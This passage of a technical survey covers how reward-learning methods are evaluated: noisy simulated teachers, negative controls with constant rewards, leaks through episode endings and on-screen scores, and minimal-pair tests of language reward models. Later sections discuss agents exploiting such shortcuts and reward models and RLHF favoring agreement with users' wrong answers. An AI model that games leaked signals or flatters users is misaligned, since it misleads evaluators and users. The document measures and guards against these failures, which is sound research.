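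In 2021, *B-Pref* used these teachers to test a version of Christiano and colleagues' method and PEBBLE, then the state of the art, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE starts by exploring without any reward, so that the first questions put to the teacher cover varied behavior. It did better on most tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well when teachers answered perfectly, skipped questions or declared ties, but they often did poorly with the random-choice and mistaken teachers.

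On the four-legged Quadruped robot, teachers that skipped questions or declared ties led to higher scores than a perfect teacher did. A perfect teacher must pick a winner even between nearly equal clips, which may push their learned rewards apart. On Quadruped, PEBBLE also learned most from pairs on which its reward networks disagreed or were uncertain, although the teacher called more of these pairs ties.

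In *B-Pref*, the learner allowed for random answers using Christiano and colleagues' method, but this barely helped it cope with wrong answers. The method allows for only 5% of answers to be wrong, and the simulated teacher that made mistakes got 10% wrong.

The training loss partly explains why one wrong answer in ten does so much damage. Suppose the learned reward correctly puts one clip 10 points above another. A correct answer adds almost nothing to the loss, but a reversed one adds 10, about the same as 14 comparisons between clips with equal learned rewards. The network can reduce this loss by shrinking all its rewards or by memorizing the wrong answer, and both make the learned reward worse.

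Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, filter the answers instead. Their method uses the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. Partway through training, the answers with the lowest predicted probability are therefore the most likely to be wrong. Suppose the loss on correct answers never exceeds ρ. The network then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The reverse of that answer has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least

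$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

With ρ = 0.2, this is about 1.71, which makes any answer with a predicted probability below 18% suspect. RIME sets its threshold somewhat higher to allow for unfamiliar clips. It ignores answers beyond the threshold unless their predicted probability is below 0.1%, in which case it reverses them and trains on the result. The filter needs a reasonable reward network to start with, so RIME first trains the network to predict the exploration bonus that PEBBLE uses before the first question.

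The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, when the teacher makes mistakes. Each score is an average over five error rates of up to 30%.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah (return) | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 | 416 |
| Button Press (success) | 50% | 86% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 19% | 52% |
| Hammer (success) | 26% | 42% |

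RIME did better on every task except Cheetah, but it still needs many answers. With the number of answers fixed, raising the error rate from 10% to 30% reduced its success on Button Press from 99.9% to 38.8%, and on Hammer from 46.5% to 1.8%. Doubling the number of answers brought success on Button Press back up to 80%. Cheng and colleagues used 80,000 answers for the comparison on Hammer at 30%. A person taking five seconds per answer would need about 111 hours to give that many.

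Cheng and colleagues also report that label smoothing, the general name for the adjustment in Christiano and colleagues' method, almost entirely failed when 30% of answers were wrong. They again set the smoothing to allow for only 5% wrong answers, so this is weak evidence against smoothing that matches the actual error rate.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The mistaken teacher's errors are random and independent, but people also make systematic errors, which favor the same wrong answer each time.

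Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee in two clips. In the first, it moves quickly, which earns 5 points, but spills some coffee, which loses 3. In the second, it moves slowly, which earns 3, and spills nothing. The true totals are 2 and 3, so the second clip is better. One teacher knows this but gives the wrong answer 30% of the time by accident. Another teacher follows the formula with β = 1 but deducts only 1 point for the spill, perhaps because the camera angle hides most of it. For this teacher, the totals are 4 and 3, so it prefers the worse clip 73% of the time. The table shows how likely it is that most of a teacher's answers are wrong.

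| Number of answers | Accidental errors | Overlooked spills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 73% |
| 11 | 8% | 95% |
| 101 | 0.001% | over 99.99% |

More answers correct the first teacher's errors but make a learner more confident in the second teacher's errors. Filtering does not solve this either. If a filter like RIME's removes any of the second teacher's answers, it will tend to remove the correct ones, because they contradict the majority.

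Kharyal and colleagues derive the same distinction for a method that learns from ratings. Their algorithm, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by learned reward, and compares each clip's rank R̂ with its rating c. For example, if three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the learned reward gives them ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the average squared error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3. Now suppose the ratings people give a clip vary around an average of μ. The expected squared error is

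$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat R - c)^2\right] = (\hat R - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The learned reward does not affect the variance, so training moves the rank toward the average rating. Random variation is harmless in the long run as long as better clips have higher average ratings. If people consistently rate a worse clip higher, R4 learns the wrong order. The derivation does not account for the algorithm's random choice of clips, so it does not show how many ratings are enough.

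In comparison learning, even random errors do not average out completely unless the learner's formula allows for them. If a teacher reverses 10% of answers, a vastly better clip is preferred only 90% of the time. The plain Bradley-Terry formula converts that 90% into a reward gap of about 2.2 points, however large the true gap is. The learner can still tell which clip is better but loses information about how much better, which an agent needs when it weighs one large benefit against several small drawbacks.

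The short-sighted teacher in *B-Pref* seems to be a mild test of systematic error. Cheng and colleagues ran PEBBLE with a perfect and a short-sighted teacher on four tasks. The short-sighted teacher clearly lowered the average score only on Walker, from 877 to 763, and even there the results varied widely between runs. One explanation is that clips can start at any point in an episode, so the same posture appears near the end of some clips and the beginning of others. The reward network's input does not include the posture's position in the clip, so the network cannot learn a preference for late steps, and the teacher's answers mostly look noisy. A teacher who overlooks spills is a harder test, because a spill is a feature of the state and the network can learn to give it too little weight.

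### Demonstrators with a known bias

A systematic error does less harm if the learner knows about it, and can even help. Suppose a demonstrator can take 1 point now or wait two steps for R points, and the learner doesn't know R. A patient demonstrator waits if R is above 1. An impatient one, who halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, waits only if R/4 is above 1, so a learner who knows about the impatience and sees the demonstrator wait can infer that R is above 4.

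Suppose R is really 3, so the impatient demonstrator takes the 1 point. A learner that knows about the impatience correctly concludes that R is below 4, but one that assumes patience concludes that R is below 1. An agent trained on the second estimate will never wait, although waiting is better. Further demonstrations would not correct the error, because the demonstrator would make the same choice each time.

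The impatient demonstrator can also be more informative. If R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, the patient demonstrator waits seven times out of eight, so the choice carries about 0.54 bits of information. The impatient demonstrator waits half the time, so the choice carries 1 bit. In *The Impacts of Known and Unknown Demonstrator Irrationality on Reward Inference*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that treating a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy led to poor inferences, but that a biased demonstrator could reveal more about the reward than a rational one if the learner modeled the bias correctly.

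The bias is hard to identify, because a patient person for whom R is 0.5 and an impatient person for whom R is 3 would both take the 1 point. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the demonstrator's way of planning from data. This could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, their method had to replace an exact planning algorithm with an approximate one that a neural network could learn, and this reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it.

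### Do simulated teachers predict results with people?

The largest comparison of human and simulated data is Orsini and colleagues' study of over 500,000 agents. The reward formula and discriminator inputs that worked best with human demonstrations differed from those that worked best with simulated ones. With human demonstrations, the discriminator also worked better when it was smaller, learned more slowly and had stronger safeguards against memorization. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a discriminator can memorize the idiosyncrasies of human demonstrations more easily than those of a trained policy. They conclude that algorithms tuned only on synthetic demonstrations may perform poorly with human ones.

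The human demonstrators differed from the programs. People sometimes pause to think, so in the same situation they may do nothing or make the decisive movement. They may also have pursued a slightly different goal. The environment gives its highest reward when the door is fully open, but a person might stop a little earlier. Some of the hammering demonstrations had such low returns that they were probably failures.

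The mismatch in episode length may explain part of the result, since a learner with a fixed number of steps cannot exactly match people who stopped when they were satisfied. In theory, AIRL's formula can penalize a learner without limit for entering states that the demonstrator never visits, while GAIL's formula bounds the penalty. This could be why GAIL's formula did better with human data. A program with a similar stopping rule might have produced the same reversal, so the study does not show that the cause was specific to humans.

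Kharyal and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Eight people rated clips of two simulated robots, Reacher and the one-legged Hopper. The researchers trained a reward on 100 ratings from each participant and compared the resulting policies with ones based on simulated ratings, which sorted clips into classes by true return. The simulated ratings led to slightly better policies. With human ratings, R4 beat an older rating method, averaging a return of 1,410 against 724 on Hopper and −27.7 against −44.6 on Reacher. It had also beaten that method on Reacher when the ratings were simulated.

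People rated differently from the program, even though the outcome was similar. They used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. R4 may still have worked because it needs only the order of a person's rating classes, not a common scale.

The instructions also made the task easier. Participants learned that staying near the target was better than reaching it and leaving, and that slow, controlled movements were better than fast ones. This guidance brought their judgments closer to the true reward and warned them about the kind of spinning that Tien and colleagues' agent had learned on Reacher. Participants could practice first and skip any clip they were unsure about. Six of the eight participants gave machine learning, reinforcement learning or artificial intelligence as their field.

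People given less guidance agreed with a program much less often. Cheng and colleagues asked five students from unrelated fields, who knew only that the robot should do backflips, to compare clips of Hopper. Their answers differed from those of a hand-written reward nearly 40% of the time. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 answers and did much better than PEBBLE.

This success is hard to explain if the disagreements were random. When a teacher reverses 40% of answers at random, each answer carries about 0.03 bits of information about the correct one. A hundred such answers carry about 3 bits, enough to choose between eight possible rewards. The students' answers probably carried much more. They may have disagreed with the program mainly about clips of similar quality, or judged backflips by a consistent standard that the hand-written reward did not capture. In either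 case, a simulated teacher with a 40% error rate would be a poor model of these students. Cheng and colleagues note that real human errors may differ from those in *B-Pref*.

### A simulated supervisor that fits human data

The most direct test of a simulated person is in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, a person watches a robot learn and takes over the controls when it needs help, so a simulated supervisor must decide when to take over and what to do.

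The researchers first recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. People tended to intervene after the robot had made no progress for a while, whereas earlier simulated supervisors often intervened when the robot's current action was poor. On average, a person's correction left the robot about 3.2 times as many steps from the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for actions in human demonstrations. About 30% of the interventions moved the robot further from success.

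Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a supervisor that is more likely to intervene when the estimated value of the robot's situation has risen by less than a threshold over the last few steps. Its corrections come from a half-trained policy that succeeds 50–70% of the time. They compared it with a supervisor that reacts to poor actions and one that intervenes at random, at the same rate as people.

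For the main test, four people supervised six learning methods on two tasks, for 48 runs in total. Ranking the methods by final success rate gave the same order with the progress-based supervisor as with the people, a rank correlation of 1.0. The rankings from the other two simulated supervisors matched less closely. Random interventions made one of the methods, HIL, look better, while the supervisor that reacted to poor actions favored another, HG-DAgger.

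A correlation of 1.0 would be unlikely by chance, even with three supervisors to choose from, because six methods can be ranked in 720 orders. But it is still limited evidence. Two of the methods failed to learn within the time allowed, so their order means little, and three others are variants of one design. With only four people, the human ranking could also change if somebody repeated the study. If two neighboring methods swapped places, the correlation would fall to 0.94. The researchers had also chosen the progress-based supervisor's settings to fit human interventions on tasks from the same collection, so the result does not show that the supervisor would work for very different tasks.

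The supervisor was much less accurate at predicting individual decisions. On held-out human data, it identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, but people had intervened at only 17.5% of the moments it selected. The figures were 45% and 11% for the supervisor that reacted to poor actions, and 8% and 8% for the random one. A simulated person can therefore rank algorithms correctly without predicting most individual decisions, as long as its errors do not favor some algorithms over others.

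### What could reconcile these results

The human studies conflict less when we consider how each simulation worked. The demonstrations in Orsini and colleagues' study came from a policy trained to maximize the true reward, with no adjustment to resemble people. In the supervision study, the two programs based on simpler assumptions also did worse than the one built around human behavior. Both results suggest that a simulated teacher chosen for convenience can mislead, while one that fits human data may be useful on similar tasks.

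The type of data probably matters too. A person who rates an existing clip affects only its label, whereas a demonstrator also determines which states appear in the data, so pauses and early endings change the learner's inputs. This would make ratings easier to simulate than demonstrations. Guidance is another likely factor, since Kharyal and colleagues explained in detail what to reward and Cheng and colleagues did not. The studies also differ in their tasks and algorithms, so comparing them cannot establish how much each factor contributes. An experiment in which all participants rated the same clips, but only some received detailed instructions and the rest were told only the goal, could isolate the effect of guidance.

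The studies also measured different things. Kharyal and colleagues compared how well one algorithm performed with human and simulated ratings, while Teegavarapu and colleagues compared how several algorithms ranked. A small drop in performance with people can put an algorithm behind a rival, but the ranking can also stay the same when every algorithm does much worse. Developers need the ranking to hold with people when they choose between algorithms, and the performance to hold when they decide whether a robot is ready for use.

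GAIL's bias on EarlyTerm in DERAIL should also appear with human data, because it follows from the reward formula alone. Behavioral cloning's high scores on LargestSum and ProcGoal might not carry over to human data, because they came from flawless demonstrations.

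## Checks that a good score requires a learned reward

The choice between human and simulated teachers matters only if a task's score depends on what the learner learns from them. To test this with a negative control, the experimenter replaces the learned reward with an uninformative one, such as zero, a constant or random numbers, trains a new policy with the same algorithm, and scores that policy by the true reward. If the score barely falls, the task cannot rank reward learning methods, because a method that learned nothing would do about as well as one that learned the true reward.

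In an early example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov and his coauthors ran GAIL on the one-legged Hopper robot with an untrained discriminator fixed at ½, so every step earned the same positive reward. The policy reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the demonstrator's, without using any demonstrations. As on EarlyTerm+, a constant positive reward favors long episodes, which on Hopper means staying upright. A GAIL return of up to a third of the demonstrator's on this task is therefore no evidence that the policy learned anything from the demonstrations. The policy also beat behavioral cloning, but this comparison is less informative because the researchers had kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations to make imitation harder.

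### Trivial rewards on offline benchmarks

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps, without letting the agent try anything new. It suits reward learning because people can compare recorded clips without anyone having to run a partly trained robot. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) wanted to compare ways of choosing which clips to show people. They first checked whether D4RL, a popular collection of offline data sets, was suitable.

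They replaced every reward in a data set with zero, or with the data set's average reward, and trained policies with four common algorithms. Their main table covers one of these, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), on 17 data sets with three runs each. In the data set names below, "random" means the data come from a policy that acts at random, "medium" from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" from a mixture of policies, and "expert" from a well-trained policy.

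| Data set | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| Flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5% |
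| HalfCheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0% |
| Hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0% |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 1,045.6 | 0% |
| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0% |

The last column measures how much of the score depends on the reward. If T is the score with the true reward, and b and w are the best and worst of the three alternatives, then

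$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(T - b,\; 0)}{T - w}$$

On HalfCheetah-medium, training with the average reward closed 97.5% of the gap between the random policy's score and the score from training with the true reward, a degradation of 2.5%. On six of the 17 data sets, training with the average reward did better than training with the true one.

Shin and colleagues kept the five data sets with a degradation of about 20% or more: the two mazes, a traffic simulation called Flow-merge, HalfCheetah-random and a robot-arm kitchen task. In the mazes, the recordings show a ball moving to many random places, so copying them does not reveal which place is the goal.

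The cutoff was a judgment call. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier workshop version, set it at 25%, which would exclude HalfCheetah-random. Whether that data set should be included is doubtful anyway, because its degradation reflects a gap of 59 points on a robot that scores about 4,000 when trained on better data.

The HalfCheetah-expert result is also weak evidence for Shin and colleagues' conclusion that expert data make a learned reward unnecessary. AWR scored only 467.8 on this dataset with the true reward, about a ninth of its score on medium data. When training fails even with the true reward, the control cannot show whether the reward matters.

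Shin and colleagues then trained policies on rewards learned from comparisons, and their results show the effect of skipping the control. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. The average-reward column is calculated from the figures above.

| Data set | Average reward | Learned reward, random questions | Learned reward, selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
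| Maze2D-umaze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Maze2D-medium | −16 | 72 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| Hopper-medium | 104 | 90 | 94 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 108 | 98 | 98 |

A score of 94 on Hopper-medium does not show that a method learned a useful reward, because a constant reward scores 104. The same score on Maze2D-umaze is good evidence of reward learning, because a constant reward scores only 13 there. Learned rewards also did well on a maze task in a pilot study with six participants, where the method that selected its questions scored 122.6 on Maze2D-medium, close to the true reward's 134.6.

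Shin and colleagues also built new tasks, one of which includes a control. They recorded 1,000 random episodes of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long. They then used the same recordings to train one policy to swing the pole clockwise and another to swing it counterclockwise. The recordings contain about 72 steps of motion in each direction per episode, while the clockwise policy achieved 128 steps in its direction and the counterclockwise policy 190. A program that didn't use the teacher's answers would behave the same way in both cases, so it could not succeed at both. The two versions of EarlyTerm provide the same control.

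### Why a wrong reward can produce good behavior

For AWR, the explanation follows from the training formula. AWR works like behavioral cloning but gives each recorded action a weight of

$$\exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here R is the return that followed the action in the recording, V(s) is the average return from that state, and β sets how strongly the difference between them affects the action's weight. If every reward is zero, R and V(s) are zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes behavioral cloning, which is enough for a good score when the data is good.

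If episodes vary in length, a constant reward affects which recordings the policy favors. Suppose that two recordings pass through the same state, after which one lasts 10 more steps and the other lasts 20. With a reward of 1 per step and no discounting, V(s) is 15. If β is 10, the weights are e^(−0.5) and e^(0.5), or 0.61 and 1.65, so the policy copies the longer recording 2.7 times as strongly. With a constant reward of −1, it would favor the shorter one by the same factor. As Shin and colleagues note, the end of an episode reveals information about the task.

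Their scores fit this account. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, and the average reward beat zero on all five Hopper data sets. The relative difference was largest on Hopper-random, where the average reward scored 129.8 and zero scored 29.1. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, and the average reward did better than zero on three HalfCheetah data sets and worse on two. Zero and a nonzero constant are therefore different controls, and an experimenter who tried only zero would have missed the leak on Hopper-random.

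Some policies trained on wrong rewards do much better than the data, which copying cannot explain. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents using five offline algorithms. Their wrong rewards were zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. In the Hopper-medium data, the robot stays up for 457 steps on average. Policies trained with the ATAC algorithm kept it up for 808 steps with the true reward and for about 1,000, the maximum, with each of the wrong rewards.

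The explanation has two parts. First, offline algorithms are pessimistic: they assume that actions missing from the data would turn out badly, because they cannot try them. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximizing its given reward among only those policies that stay within the recorded states and actions in the long run. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Second, many data sets have a helpful bias, in that the policies that can stay within the data also do the task well, so the choice of reward has little effect on performance.

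A small grid world illustrates both parts. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava. A recording ends as soon as the agent touches lava, but the agent can stay at the key indefinitely, so the longest recordings are the successful ones. Li and colleagues used a planning method that subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for an action that appears n times in the data and gives recordings cut short the lowest possible value. This method found the same successful policy with all three wrong rewards. Behavioral cloning failed because it also copied steps from recordings that ended badly.

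Two details of the larger experiment make the wrong rewards look somewhat better than they are. First, when Li and colleagues used wrong rewards on the Hopper and Walker data, they deleted the steps on which the robot falls, but they didn't do this in the main runs with the true reward. On Hopper-random, ATAC kept the robot up for 79 steps with the true reward and 714 with a zero reward. With the same deletion, the true reward's figure rose to 567, within the margin of error of 714. Second, they chose the degree of pessimism separately for each data set and reward by looking at the true score, so the tuning gave even the wrong-reward runs some information about the true reward.

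Wrong rewards usually did worse than the true one on the medium-replay data, where a policy can stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. On most HalfCheetah data sets, wrong rewards did no better than behavioral cloning. These results seem to conflict with those of Shin and colleagues, who found almost no degradation on Hopper-medium-replay and HalfCheetah-medium. This is probably because their algorithm, AWR, stayed close to behavioral cloning even with the true reward, so the reward could improve little. A stronger algorithm can do better on the same data, but only if the reward is right.

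Whether a good score requires a learned reward can depend on the algorithm as much as on the data. On Walker-medium, replacing the true reward with zero hardly changed how long ATAC's policies stayed up (977 and 1,000 steps). With another algorithm, CQL, the same change reduced the time from 991 steps to 105. A control therefore applies to a particular combination of data set and algorithm, and running it with one algorithm doesn't validate a comparison of reward learning methods that uses another.

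Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards when evaluating any offline algorithm, and they propose a measure of data bias based on the lowest of the three resulting scores. The highest score is more relevant for testing reward learning. If the true reward scores 100 and the wrong rewards score 95, 95 and 0, their measure indicates no bias, even though two of the three wrong rewards nearly solve the task. The formula used by Shin and colleagues would give a degradation of 5%, which would rule the task out.

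### Leaks through episode endings and displayed scores

A designer can create such a leak by accident. The robot-arm benchmark Meta-World normally records 500 steps per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Li and colleagues changed it so that an attempt ends when the robot reaches its goal. After this change, two of the pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat behavioral cloning even when they were trained with wrong rewards. Li and colleagues note that the original recordings have no such bias in general.

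Christiano and colleagues had removed both kinds of leak from their own experiments in 2017. Instead of ending an episode when a robot fell, they gave a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In seven Atari games, they hid the ends of lives and episodes from the agent and covered the score with a black box. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, since either could stand in for the score.

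The seals library packages these repairs as wrappers, pieces of code that sit between an environment and the learning algorithm. The source code of seals includes three that matter here:

- *AutoResetWrapper* hides the end of an episode and starts the next one immediately, so the agent experiences one continuous stream of steps.
- *AbsorbAfterDoneWrapper* moves the agent to an absorbing state instead of ending the episode.
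- *MaskScoreWrapper* fills chosen rectangles of the screen with a constant color.

With either of the first two and a fixed number of steps, a constant reward adds up to the same total whatever the agent does, so a robot can no longer learn to stay upright from it.

The right wrapper depends on the task. In MountainCar, a car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top of a hill. With automatic restarts, it would lose 1 point on every step whether or not it climbed the hill. A wrapper that adds an absorbing state with a reward of 0, its default, keeps the original goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) advises researchers who force episodes to a fixed length to explain how this biases the set of optimal policies.

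The renovated environments also add information to the agent's observations. According to Gleave and colleagues, the observations include everything needed to compute the true reward. Otherwise a method could fail because the reward depends on information missing from its network's input.

The repairs are incomplete for Atari. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*, the library's change log, lists score masking for seven games, but most of the package's Atari environments still show the score, according to its description, HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*. Some leaks may also be tolerable. The documentation of imitation gives the example of a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube, with episodes that end if it falls over. Ending the episode teaches the robot to stay upright, but it still has to learn nearly all of the task. Researchers should still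 disclose the leak, according to the documentation.

Replacing the learned reward with a constant reveals a leak through episode endings but not one through a displayed score. A constant reward doesn't use the digits on the screen, so the control's score falls as it should. But a reward network trained on comparisons can still learn to read the digits and ignore the game. To detect this, the experimenter has to cover the displayed score and retrain, or test how well a simple rule does using only the suspect part of the input.

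### A keyword rule with a perfect score

A recent example of this kind of test comes from outside reward learning. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 artificial tasks in which a language model diagnoses a failed GPU training run. The model reads settings and log excerpts, names the fault, calculates some quantities and corrects the settings. A program grades the answer and gives partial credit, so no learned reward is involved.

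An early version leaked the answers through metadata in the prompts, so a rule that only looked for keywords scored 1.000. A model could also have earned full marks by learning the keywords, even though the grader was correct. After Sagtani and Garg repaired the prompts, the rule scored 0.296, close to the 0.31 to 0.34 that the model they later trained scored before training. On the repaired prompts, gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.676.

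They applied similar reasoning to a stage of training. On tasks unlike those used in training, their full procedure raised the model's score from 0.340 to 0.858, but the score was 0.855 without the final stage of reinforcement learning. Comparing the full procedure only with the untrained model would have hidden how little that stage added.

### How to run the check

1. Train a policy on the true reward. If it does no better than behavioral cloning or a random policy, choose another task or algorithm, because a learned reward has no room to help.
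2. Retrain with zero, a positive constant, a negative constant and random rewards. Use the same data, algorithm, number of runs and amount of tuning as for the learned rewards.
3. Compare each learned reward with the best of these controls, and report both scores.
4. List the inputs that could reveal the answer, such as a score display or metadata. Cover them and retrain, or see how well a simple rule does with those inputs alone.

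If the score falls in the second step and holds up in the fourth, the reward matters on this task and the listed shortcuts do not explain the result. The task may still not measure the failure it is meant to test. LargestSum in DERAIL would pass these checks, because an agent with a constant reward has no reason to prefer either half of the numbers and would do no better than chance. But state-only rewards fail on it even with two numbers, so a low score may have nothing to do with high-dimensional input.

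## Tests of language reward models and what their scores predict

A language reward model can have billions of parameters and accepts any text, so researchers can't derive its failures by hand as they can for RiskyPath. Instead, they test it with minimal pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt that differ in one property, such as length, confidence, formatting or agreement with the user. The difference between the model's two scores shows how much that property raises or lowers the learned reward. The test requires no policy training, so a researcher can run thousands of pairs in minutes.

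A minimal pair seems to satisfy DERAIL's isolation requirement by construction. But editing one property of a text usually changes another.

### One pair worked through

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and a reward model gives three correct responses these invented scores:

| Response | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is 102. | 4 | 4.0 |
| I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 102. | 11 | 2.5 |
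| After multiplying these two numbers, we find the answer is 102. | 11 | 3.4 |

The first two responses form a minimal pair for hedging. The direct answer scores 1.5 higher than the hedged one, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model predicts that a person would choose it 82% of the time. But the hedge also nearly triples the length. The third response, which is as long as the second but has no hedge, scores 0.6 less than the first. Length may therefore explain 0.6 of the gap, which leaves 0.9 for hedging, or a predicted preference of 71%. This control is imperfect because the third response mentions a calculation, which could also affect the score. Using several different fillers would help average out such effects.

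Agreeing with the user can also change a response's length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A test that compares a critical response with a supportive rewrite will therefore probably test for both agreement and length, unless the lengths are matched.

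### Length, hedging and agreement

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent set of such tests. It covers five reward models, four near the top of current rankings and an older one based on the DeBERTa network.

The test for length bias used school math problems. A language model solved each problem 100 times, and the test paired one correct solution with one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

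The DeBERTa model usually chose the correct solution when it was long but did no better than chance when it was shorter. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and apparently overcorrected. A test for only a preference for long answers would not have detected this bias. The penalty for length may be partly justified, though, since a solution almost three times as long has more room for padding and mistakes.

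The hedging test used a prefix like the one in the worked pair. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to do a task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged incorrect one, and a direct incorrect one last. All five models preferred direct incorrect answers to hedged incorrect ones. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one by an average of 22.6%. Length alone is unlikely to explain these results, because the DeBERTa model preferred long answers in the math test but still penalized the hedge.

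To test agreement, they added a suggested answer to the user's message. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. Ideal results are 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong answer | Prefers the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
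| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B is clearly biased toward agreeing with the user. It almost always kept the correct answer when the user supported it, but abandoned it more than half the time when the user suggested a wrong one.

The DeBERTa result is harder to interpret because the model switched away from the correct answer about 40% of the time even when the user had suggested that answer. Much of its 63.3% may therefore be instability. The selection of questions probably contributed to this instability, since a model that guesses among four options will pass the filter on a quarter of the questions, and a small change to the prompt can then produce a different guess. A control in which the user adds a remark without suggesting an answer would help separate agreement from instability.

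Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. For length, they averaged the reward model's internal representations of long correct answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and removed the resulting direction from the representations before the model computed its final score. This reduced the length bias and lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging. It failed for agreement, because changes that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems.

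### What two pairs can show

The software tool described in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) includes a scan for such biases, with one to three default pairs for each. Nadaf ran the scan on two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The results are in Cohen's d, an average difference divided by a standard deviation. A positive value means the biased response scored higher.

| Bias | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
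|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Agreement | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |
| Repetition | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Two pairs give almost no information about the standard deviation, so −11.92 is not reliable evidence of a very large effect, even though psychologists usually call 0.8 large. If the score differences in two pairs are −1.0 and −1.2, their average is −1.1 and d is about −7.8, but if they are −0.2 and −2.0, the average is the same and d is about −0.9. With one pair the standard deviation is zero, which explains the infinite values.

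Two pairs also can't reliably show the direction of a bias, because a reward model with no consistent bias would favor the same side in both pairs half the time. With eight pairs, it would favor the same side in all eight less than 1% of the time. Estimating a rate to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 pairs. Nadaf warns that the default pairs are only diagnostic and recommends using 10 to 30 times as many and reporting confidence intervals.

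An average can also hide important failures, since a reward model may penalize agreement with false claims on average and still reward it on a third of prompts. Fein and colleagues found that later Skywork models still preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 43% of the time, so Skywork's average of −5.82 could mislead readers into thinking that its developers had solved the problem.

### How training can amplify agreement

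Whether training makes a bias worse depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when a policy will agree with users' false beliefs more often after training. Their starting point is the same formula that Luo and colleagues used for wrong-drawer failures. Let p be the share of responses that agree with a false claim before training, r the learned reward and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the initial policy. If m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over correcting ones, the share changes by

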